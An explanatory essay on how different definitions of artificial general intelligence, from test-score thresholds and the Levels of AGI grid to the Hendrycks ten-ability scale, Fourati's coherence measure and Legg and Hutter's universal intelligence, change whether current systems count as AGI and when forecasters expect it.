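# Test Scores, Tools and Social Practice: How the Definition of Intelligence Changes What Counts as AGI

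## What the dispute is about and the distinctions it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Companies state it as their goal, governments mention it in policy documents, and forecasters make predictions, called timelines, of when it will exist. Researchers have disagreed about what "broad" and "abilities" mean for as long as they have used the term AGI.

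Some informed people think AGI is already here, while others looking at the same systems think it is decades away. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says it arrived with the first large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before it was popular, thinks current systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent machine would not need to train on the whole internet first. Musser reported both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, the same month that OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said they thought AGI had arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at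 every task was 2047.

More facts about AI systems might not settle the dispute over what counts as AGI. In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the two sides in the debate that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

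### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races by the University of Maryland physicist Mark Gubrud, describes AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human. Gubrud cared whether such systems could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and did not require them to be conscious or to resemble the brain.

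Few people noticed, and the term was invented again around 2002. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin and emailed friends for a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love it, and in MIRI's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* he complains that it lacked pizazz. But the obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that a champion chess program was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

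Timing explains some of the appeal of the term AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that it caught on among researchers who felt that projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone with more limited goals.

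Goertzel also liked the term's similarity to the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. So within a few years the term had become associated both with replacing people in real operations (Gubrud) and with mental testing. Goertzel's own loose definition didn't fit either association especially well, since it called for self-understanding, autonomy and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. He conceded that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had by then collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

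### Four families of definition

Aguilera Briones sorts today's definitions by what each one counts as the achievement. He identifies five families and a position that rejects the question. Three of the families rest on how well a system performs across a range of tasks. This report can treat those three as one, which leaves four positions, counting the rejection.

- Test performance: a system is AGI if it reaches a set level on a broad set of cognitive tasks, as in the proposal by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, where the bar is the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult.
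- Economic substitution: a system is AGI if it can do people's work, or in the words of OpenAI's charter if it belongs to the "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Efficiency of learning: intelligence is the efficiency with which a system picks up skill at tasks that are new to it, so that skill alone proves little; the AI researcher François Chollet is the main proponent.
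- Refusal of any threshold: there is no line to cross, either because, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues, different abilities trade off against one another and general intelligence does not exist, or because the term works mainly as the badge of a worldview, which is the conclusion of jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*.

Chollet's definition also led to a test, the ARC-AGI puzzles. He disagrees with proponents of test-performance definitions about what a score must be evidence of.

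People who favor the same family of definitions can still disagree, because short definitions leave a good deal out. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what help and how much effort are allowed, and Aguilera Briones argues that these unstated parameters largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. Skill level and breadth can also vary independently. Musser's article contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first LLMs, which were barely articulate but general. Agüera y Arcas can date AGI so early because he requires breadth but not a high level of skill. A reader who takes "AGI" to mean expert ability in everything will find his claim absurd, even though the two may agree on all the facts.

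### Three choices inside "narrow against broad"

The deeper split is often described as one between a narrow and a broad conception of intelligence. (This differs from the older contrast between narrow AI, such as a chess program, and general AI.) On the narrow conception, intelligence is what a model shows on tests. The matching test-based definition counts a system as AGI if it reaches a specified score on a set of tests. On the broad conception, intelligence appears in tools, shared context and social practice, or even partly consists of them. Shared context is what colleagues know about a project, its people and its past decisions, most of which they never write down. A social practice is an activity, such as law or medicine, in which a community maintains and revises the standards of success. A situated definition of AGI is one based on this broad conception.

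The "narrow against broad" distinction lumps together three choices that people can make separately: what to assess, where to assess it, and what the assessment has to establish.

An accountant might sit a professional examination without a calculator and then again with one. She might also be assessed at her own firm, where she has accounting software, ten years of client files, a colleague who knows tax law, and the authority to sign.

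The two examinations differ only in the unit of assessment, which changes from the woman alone to the woman with a tool. At the firm, the unit could also be the woman and her colleagues, or the whole firm. For AI, the corresponding units are the bare model, the model with tools, a team of people and AI, and an institution. A bare model becomes a model with tools through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and passes its actions on. The harness can greatly affect the result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores appear in public under the same model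 name. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that researchers use the word "agent" just as loosely, both for a system that merely calls a tool and for one that pursues a long objective on its own.

An assessor also has to choose a unit for the human side. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" has no fixed reference, since people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. If the model may search the web but the accountant it is compared with may not use a calculator, the assessor learns little about either.

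The setting is a separate distinction. An exam question comes with all the information the candidate needs, and the examiner already has the answer. At the firm, the client's records have gaps, the client may have asked the wrong question, and somebody has to judge when the work is good enough to send. Mitchell warns that a machine with a given score on the bar exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do. Some definitions of AGI state the setting explicitly. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of a recent Anthropic model, defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The review judges that the model "almost" qualifies, and adds that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

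When the setting goes unstated, people talk past each other. In November 2026 Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, made together with the company's Claude model. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) records the reply of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who observed that no car yet drives itself in all conditions. Musk was looking at a problem with a definite answer and LeCun at the open road. (Theirs was a dispute about superintelligence, with physical skill mixed in, but disputes about AGI often go the same way.)

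Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system must be able to do something or must have had some effect. An accountant may be able to run the firm's year-end audit but never have done it because nobody asked her. A capability standard would count what she can do, while an outcome standard would count what she has changed, such as the number of errors that reach the tax office. For AI, a capability standard usually measures what a system can do when someone prompts it well. The term "transformative AI" uses an outcome standard, since it refers to AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever abilities it lacks. According to press reports cited by jasmi.news, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits. That definition mixes the two standards, since it refers to an ability but measures it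 in profits, which depend on customers, prices and competitors. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, which may happen at different times.

The capability standard is hard to separate from actual use. One threshold forecasters use is whether more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025 could feasibly be automated, even if they have not been. Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone could establish this without deploying the systems. Similarly, the accountant's employer can guess from her exam results that she could run the audit, but at some point somebody has to let her try it to find out.

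The choices can also be made separately in practice. An examiner could put the bare unit into a real setting by calling the accountant into a client meeting with no laptop, or put a wide unit into a closed test by giving her whole team a case study with a model answer. The only pairing that makes no sense is a closed test with an outcome standard, because a closed test changes nobody's accounts. Four units, each with three workable pairings of setting and standard, give twelve ways to ask "is it as capable as a human?" Much of the public argument is between two extremes, one judging a model by what it can do on a closed test and the other judging an institution by what has changed through real work. The positions in between get less attention than they deserve. One of them applies a capability standard to a model with tools doing real work, which is neither narrow nor broad in the usual sense.

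### How a definition becomes a forecast

A forecaster needs more than a definition to predict when AGI will arrive. She starts with a concept, such as the cognitive versatility of an educated adult, and picks a measure for it, perhaps the score on a battery of tests. She then sets a threshold, the level at which she will call a system AGI, and fits a trend to predict when systems will reach it.

For a measure that rises steadily the arithmetic is simple. If the best system now scores m, the threshold is θ and the score rises by r points a year, the wait in years is

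T = (θ − m) / r.

A hypothetical system that scores 60 and gains 10 points a year would reach 80 in two years and 95 in three and a half. Some measures grow by doubling instead, so the wait is T = d × log₂(θ / m), where d is the doubling time, θ the threshold and m the current score. A fourfold disagreement about the threshold then changes the wait by only two doubling times, which may be less than the forecasters' uncertainty about whether the trend will hold. How much the threshold matters therefore depends on the shape of the trend. Changing the measure is more drastic because it replaces the current score m, the rate of gain r and the threshold θ all at once.

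Many definitions leave out something needed to decide whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's charter refers to "most" economically valuable work without giving a number, although a declaration of AGI by the company now has consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a revised agreement with Microsoft under which an expert panel must verify any such declaration. Drafts for regulators have similar gaps. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces a 2022 proposal by Moës to define "general purpose" AI, a looser category than AGI, as any system that scores above "x%" on an official European test suite. Moës thought this the most accurate option but hard to roll out. His alternative relied on developers' own reports of how many tasks from an official list their systems could foreseeably carry out. It was easier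 to introduce but full of loopholes.

A definition that works well for forecasting may work badly for other purposes. According to Aguilera Briones, forecasters need a measure with a visible trend, regulators and courts need a rule that independent judges would apply in the same way, and people who want an early warning will accept false alarms that a court could not. These differences probably explain part of the appeal of test scores, which are dated and so can show a trend.

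One claim in this dispute is that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not under another. Aguilera Briones offers some support for this. He examined the argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that they qualified only if AGI was defined by performance on tasks chosen by the person making the argument. They did not qualify under more demanding test-based definitions or Chollet's, and whether they met the economic definition was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his results illustrate the claim more than they prove it.

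The other, stronger claim is that disputes about timelines are at bottom disputes about definition, or what philosophers call verbal disputes: disagreements that disappear once the parties agree on what a word means. This does not follow from the weaker claim. Two forecasters may share a concept, a measure and a threshold and still disagree about how the trend will continue. They may also disagree about construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure), which depends on evidence as well as choice of words. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for "some, but not all" of the disagreement, and say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Their synthesis of existing literature, which language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, does not measure how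 much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Measuring that would require holding the definition fixed and seeing how far apart the forecast dates remain.

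## The case for defining AGI by test performance

The case for defining AGI by test scores starts from a problem of trust. A company that announces AGI may gain money and influence from the announcement, so other people need a way to check it. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A claim that a system is AGI must be one that outsiders can check.
2. Outsiders can check such a claim only with tasks that somebody fixed in advance, along with a rule for scoring them.
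3. So a definition of AGI should consist of such tasks and a required score.

When a contract depends on whether a system is AGI, outsiders must be able to check the claim. Under the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declares AGI. An expert panel must verify that declaration, and Scientific American asked how the panel would decide. Without agreed tasks, its members would have only their own judgement, and whichever company lost could reject it.

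The premise about fixed tasks draws on the experience of examiners. When an accountancy board publishes its syllabus and marking scheme beforehand, it cannot raise the pass mark after seeing who has passed, and anyone who doubts a result can mark the script again. An outsider cannot check an employer's impression that an accountant is "good with clients" in this way. If the tasks for judging AGI were fixed, companies could not choose their own demonstrations, and sceptics could not ask for more each time a system improved.

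It is more defensible to claim that fixed tasks are the quickest and most repeatable way to check than that they are the only way. Judges and scientific referees reach verdicts without a scoring rule, but they give reasons that others can contest, so outsiders can still check their verdicts. They are slower and less consistent than examiners.

Checking something with a test is also different from defining it by the test. Suppose the accountant saw the exam paper the night before. Nobody would conclude from her mark that she knew accountancy, because the exam is only evidence of that knowledge. If "knowing accountancy" meant getting the mark, she would know it even though she had seen the paper. A defender of test-based definitions can answer that the score is a convention, which people adopt because they need a public rule and can revise when candidates find a way around it. That answer is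 reasonable, but anyone who gives it accepts that people have some idea of intelligence apart from the test and use it to judge when the test has failed.

### Turing's substitution

The idea of replacing a question about the mind with a test goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered answering the question "Can machines think?" by first defining its words, but he thought this dangerous. If common usage fixes what "think" means, then an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. So he replaced the question with another that he described as "closely related".

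*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the paper asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In later versions, known as the Turing test, judges instead try to tell a machine from a person.

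Turing's approach resembles the argument from checkability, since he replaced a question nobody could settle with one that an experiment could. But he did not claim to have defined thinking, let alone intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title.

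Turing also fixed the scoring rule but not the tasks. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a sum or an opinion about the weather, so a machine's builders can't prepare it for a known set of questions. But the result depends on who the interrogator is. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. Language models have since done better. Erika Johnson, who writes for the University of California San Diego, reports that researchers there found in March 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people. Few would say this showed that GPT-4.5 had more general intelligence than a person.

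### Levels instead of a finishing line

The Turing test gives a pass or a fail. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a graded scale that places systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a critical survey of definitions, quotes these terms and compares the scheme to the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars.

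The performance scale starts at level 0, "No AI", and level 1, "Emerging". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes the higher levels. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scale also covers narrow systems, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The language models of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI".

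The grid removes some apparent disagreements. In an essay with Peter Norvig, Agüera y Arcas argued for the early AGI date mentioned in the first section. According to The Decoder, DeepMind's team replied that the essay lacked any measure of performance. On the grid, what he calls AGI is level 1, and a sceptic may simply require level 2.

Morris and colleagues derived the grid from six principles, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in its summary. One is to assess capabilities rather than processes, so how a system arrives at its answers doesn't matter. Another is to assess potential rather than deployment, which restates the capability standard. Together, these two principles let an evaluator judge a system without examining its internal workings or waiting to see its effect on the labour market. A third principle, ecological validity, requires tasks that resemble what people do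 and value outside the test, which is harder to satisfy with a closed exam.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that *Levels of AGI* grades performance finely but classes generality only as "narrow" or "general". They propose five levels of generality instead, which Lassiter and Bent describe as depending on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are. A larger problem is that "the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks" has no definite meaning until somebody lists the tasks and finds skilled adults to do them. The scheme therefore falls short by the standard of the argument from checkability, because it defines levels without supplying the tests needed to assign them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Aguilera Briones also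 found no set procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks behind them. Choosing benchmarks, certifying systems and revising the scheme all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it, which also builds systems the scheme would grade.

### Ten abilities from human testing

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. To specify what matching such an adult involves, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving large numbers of people many different tests and looking at which scores rose and fell together. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

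The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI. The team scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 gained and lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | One point lost on culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Full marks |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Full marks |
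| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half marks for finding patterns, none for inferring an unstated rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Full marks for text, none for sound, few for images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Nothing on any task |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Four of six points for fluency, none of four for avoiding invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Some marks for perceiving and generating images, none for visual reasoning |
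| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Full marks for recognising speech, none for rhythm or music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Full marks for reading, writing and simple sums, none for the other seven tasks |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Most of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics, sound, vision and literacy. Speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not improve. The storage tasks are things people do without thinking, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday, remembering a shopping list, or formatting a balance sheet to the standard colleagues settled on earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored 0 because it did not keep what it learned in one conversation for use in the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. They call workarounds such as very long prompts "capability contortions" and do not accept them as a substitute for the missing ability.

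GPT-5's total score of 57% does not mean that it could do 57% of jobs. The team explicitly warns that the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. The score covers what an educated person can typically do, but not specialised know-how or any physical skill. The team also argues that economic value is a poor guide to general intelligence, because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

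The scheme is also less fixed than the argument from checkability requires. It specifies kinds of task and gives examples, but it has no official set of questions, so anyone can test a model by hand with the best materials available at the time. Companies sometimes train models on questions very like those in a known test, and an evaluator who can rephrase or replace questions can catch them. But two graders may award different scores, as the team accepts. Any examiner of AI seems to face some version of this trade-off, because published questions end up in training data, while unpublished or flexible ones require outsiders to trust the examiner's judgement, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

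Another complaint is that the bar is too high. The team explains that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every tested dimension, not just someone with a college degree, and many graduates would fall short. A deaf historian would lose points on auditory processing, and a person who cannot hold a beat would lose one for rhythm, but no one would deny that they have general intelligence. The definition would therefore exclude many of the people whose intelligence it takes as its model. One could lower the threshold, but then it would matter which points a system could miss.

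### Adding up the scores

In adding the ten scores together, the definition lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Write each score as a fraction of full marks, so that GPT-5's profile, in the order of the table, is 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.57.

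The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so it is 0 because one of the scores is 0. A third option is to take the minimum score, on the principle that a system is only as capable as its weakest ability, and that is also 0. The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or at 0, depending on how the scores are combined.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong way to combine ability scores, because mental abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning draws on working memory and learning depends on durable storage, so a severe deficit in one ability limits performance in others. But the minimum score is a poor measure of progress, because a model with perfect scores on nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 0, the same as a model that could do nothing.

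His solution is to average over a whole family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. The lower the value of p, the more the weakest scores count. Fourati computes Mₚ for every p between −1 and 1 and takes the average:

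coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. (He gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, since versions of the original paper differ by a point.)

GPT-5's coherence score of 24% depends slightly on how Fourati handles zeros. Zeros cause trouble in these formulas, so he replaces each one with 0.000001. This is why he lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when the true value is 0. With a real zero, the coherence score would be about 22%. But if GPT-5 had earned just 1% of the marks for memory storage, with everything else unchanged, its coherence score would have been about 36%. The measure is very sensitive to scores near zero, where it is hardest for a tester to tell a very poor memory from none.

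Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from Chollet's group, GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the version. This is closer to the 24% it gets on his measure than to 58%. GPT-4 got about 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, close to its 7% on his measure. This is weak evidence, because there are only two comparisons and the percentages have little to do with one another. The share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzles are, so an easier benchmark would have given a score nearer to 58%.

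The objection to simple addition still stands, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede it. They say that a total of 90% would be misleading for a hypothetical system with no memory storage, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the score. Neither side makes much of the fact that the method of averaging has no effect on which systems are AGI under the original definition, which requires 100%. Each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten scores do. The choice of average does affect how far a system seems to be from AGI, which matters a lot to someone extrapolating a trend. GPT-5 is 43 points short on one method and 76 on another. The choice would affect a panel's decision about whether AGI has arrived only if the threshold were lower, such as 90%.

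### Evidence without a threshold

Four months after that definition appeared, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded from the performance of language models that AGI already existed. Their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They do not propose an exam. They say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise without one that humans are generally intelligent and pocket calculators are not.

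Their main argument is that fairness requires judging machines by the standard we apply to people. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and no single test decides it. Johnson describes the evidence as a cascade with three tiers. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The best language models meet the two lower tiers, and most people never come near the third, so the models have already given more evidence of intelligence than we ask of one another.

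The commentary then argues that general intelligence does not require various things current models lack. Models sometimes invent facts, but people have false memories. They have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They do not set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly and spoke only when asked. They need far more data than a child does to learn a concept, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year.

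Several of these replies are too quick. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, observes that many people take general intelligence to include forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. Describing an oracle, he says, does not show they are wrong. Daniel Story thinks the definition shifts during the argument. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and some of those involve controlling a body, then requiring a body isn't human-centred prejudice, because the definition was human-centred from the start. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, describes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters here because a thing can have some general intelligence without reaching any particular human level of it.

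The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that good answers alone do not establish intelligence. In principle, a gigantic look-up table with a stored answer for every possible question could do any task that a person does at a keyboard, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When the answers come from a human, we also know that a human brain produced them, and Maudlin counts this as relevant evidence, not a bias. He compares this to judging fruit by eye. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not once you know that skilled people have been making imitations. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system functions, whatever it consists of. He thinks the *Nature* commentary takes this theory for granted.

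The look-up table refutes the claim that intelligence is simply the right behaviour, but it only slightly weakens the claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. As Maudlin grants, a table large enough to hold the answers would be larger than the visible universe, so any system of practical size that answers well across many fields must be doing something other than looking up stored replies. The argument leaves open what that is. Morris and colleagues excluded this kind of question from the start by making processes irrelevant, an approach more useful for regulation than for philosophy.

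Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more empirical case against the commentary in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions and that companies have strong financial reasons to train for them. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models were not relying on those inputs. The models also became unstable after minor changes to the questions. In another experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts.

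These are serious findings about the models in those experiments, but they also came from tests. The researchers discovered the medical models' weakness by changing the questions, and the overconfidence by comparing ratings in doubtful cases. A benchmark that did the same and penalized unwarranted confidence would detect both problems. So this evidence counts against current benchmarks more than against defining AGI by performance. The three critics also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is less relevant because productivity depends on what firms do with AI, while the commentary's claim was about what the models can do.

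They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments. Gubrud and Goertzel meant different things by the term from the start, but both required more than good answers to questions.

Marcus, one of the three, also co-wrote the October 2025 definition, so he has both proposed defining AGI by test performance and objected to inferring AGI from it. These positions are compatible if tests can show that a system is not AGI more reliably than they can show that it is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that general intelligence would presumably produce strong benchmark results, but that such results do not establish general intelligence. On that view, GPT-5's zero for memory storage is much more informative than its full marks for mathematics. However, a test-based definition needs a score that is sufficient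 for AGI as well as necessary, because otherwise no test result could establish that AGI has arrived.

### Who picks the tests

The October 2025 definition and the *Nature* commentary both judge AI by what it can do, and they deal with systems from about the same period. The definition scores the best of these systems at 57%, while the commentary says they are already AGI. Much of the difference comes from what each group decided to count. The definition gives 10 of its 100 points to storing new memories, while the commentary says that how efficiently a system learns does not affect how intelligent it is. GPT-5 loses four points under the definition for inventing facts, which the commentary excuses because people also make things up.

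The most damaging reply to the argument from checkability is that the choice of tests determines the verdict. GPT-5, for example, has 36 out of 40 points (90%) on the first four abilities in the table, which cover knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning, but 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six. Someone who tested only the first four would conclude that AGI was close, while someone who tested only the other six would conclude that it was a long way off. Both could reach these conclusions even if they published their tasks in advance and let outsiders check every mark.

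Weights involve the same discretion. Under the equal weighting in Hendrycks and colleagues, judging music and planning are each worth one point. They describe their weights as one of many possible configurations and say that others could be reasonable. Starting from human abilities is also a choice. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* interviews a researcher whose team built a test around abstraction and the prediction of short sequences, because most existing tests, including those for language models, measure what one would expect from an intelligent human.

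Defenders of test-based definitions can reasonably answer that some ways of choosing tasks and scoring rules are better than others. The ten abilities come from a theory that psychologists had developed for use on people by the 1990s, so nobody could have designed it to make language models look good or bad. (The narrower tasks and the points for each were chosen later and lack this protection.) An examiner can also choose the tasks before seeing any results, and can be someone with no stake in the outcome. Aguilera Briones criticized *Levels of AGI* on the latter point. When the choices are public, critics can also change them and recalculate the result, which they cannot do with Agüera y Arcas's sense that the first language models were already general. Fourati, for example, took GPT-5's published scores, rejected the team's way of combining them, and worked out what followed from a different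 rule, without testing the model himself.

Publishing the tasks makes a verdict checkable, but the choice of tasks still needs a defence. One possible defence is that the tasks all draw on a common ability, so a different selection would have given much the same result. This is roughly true of people, who tend to do well on one kind of mental test if they do well on others. It is less obviously true of AI. Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes systems that outperform people on advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or that answer a question perfectly until someone rewords it.

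## Whether test scores measure a general ability

Legg and Hutter tried to define the common ability that a broad set of tests would have to estimate. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they reduce the many definitions they had collected to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

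The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The best guess is one head if the coins are fair, but a player who notices that they are biased may do better with a different guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.

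K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58 as the next. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted rewards.

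A specialized system scores low on this measure. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it would learn a little in almost every environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they want a definition and not a test. They compare defining intelligence to defining randomness. If a random sequence were defined as one that passed a fixed set of statistical tests, somebody could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Likewise, if intelligence were defined by a fixed list of tasks, somebody could build a system that did them all without being intelligent.

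Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a rough version of the measure that a computer can run. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, treated each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned across a sample of them. The choice of language affects which environments are likely to come up, so a language that handles lists compactly would produce more environments about lists, and one suited to logic would produce more logical puzzles. No language is the natural one to use, and they warn that the choice can significantly affect the results. So even a measure this abstract requires someone to decide which tasks to weight most heavily.

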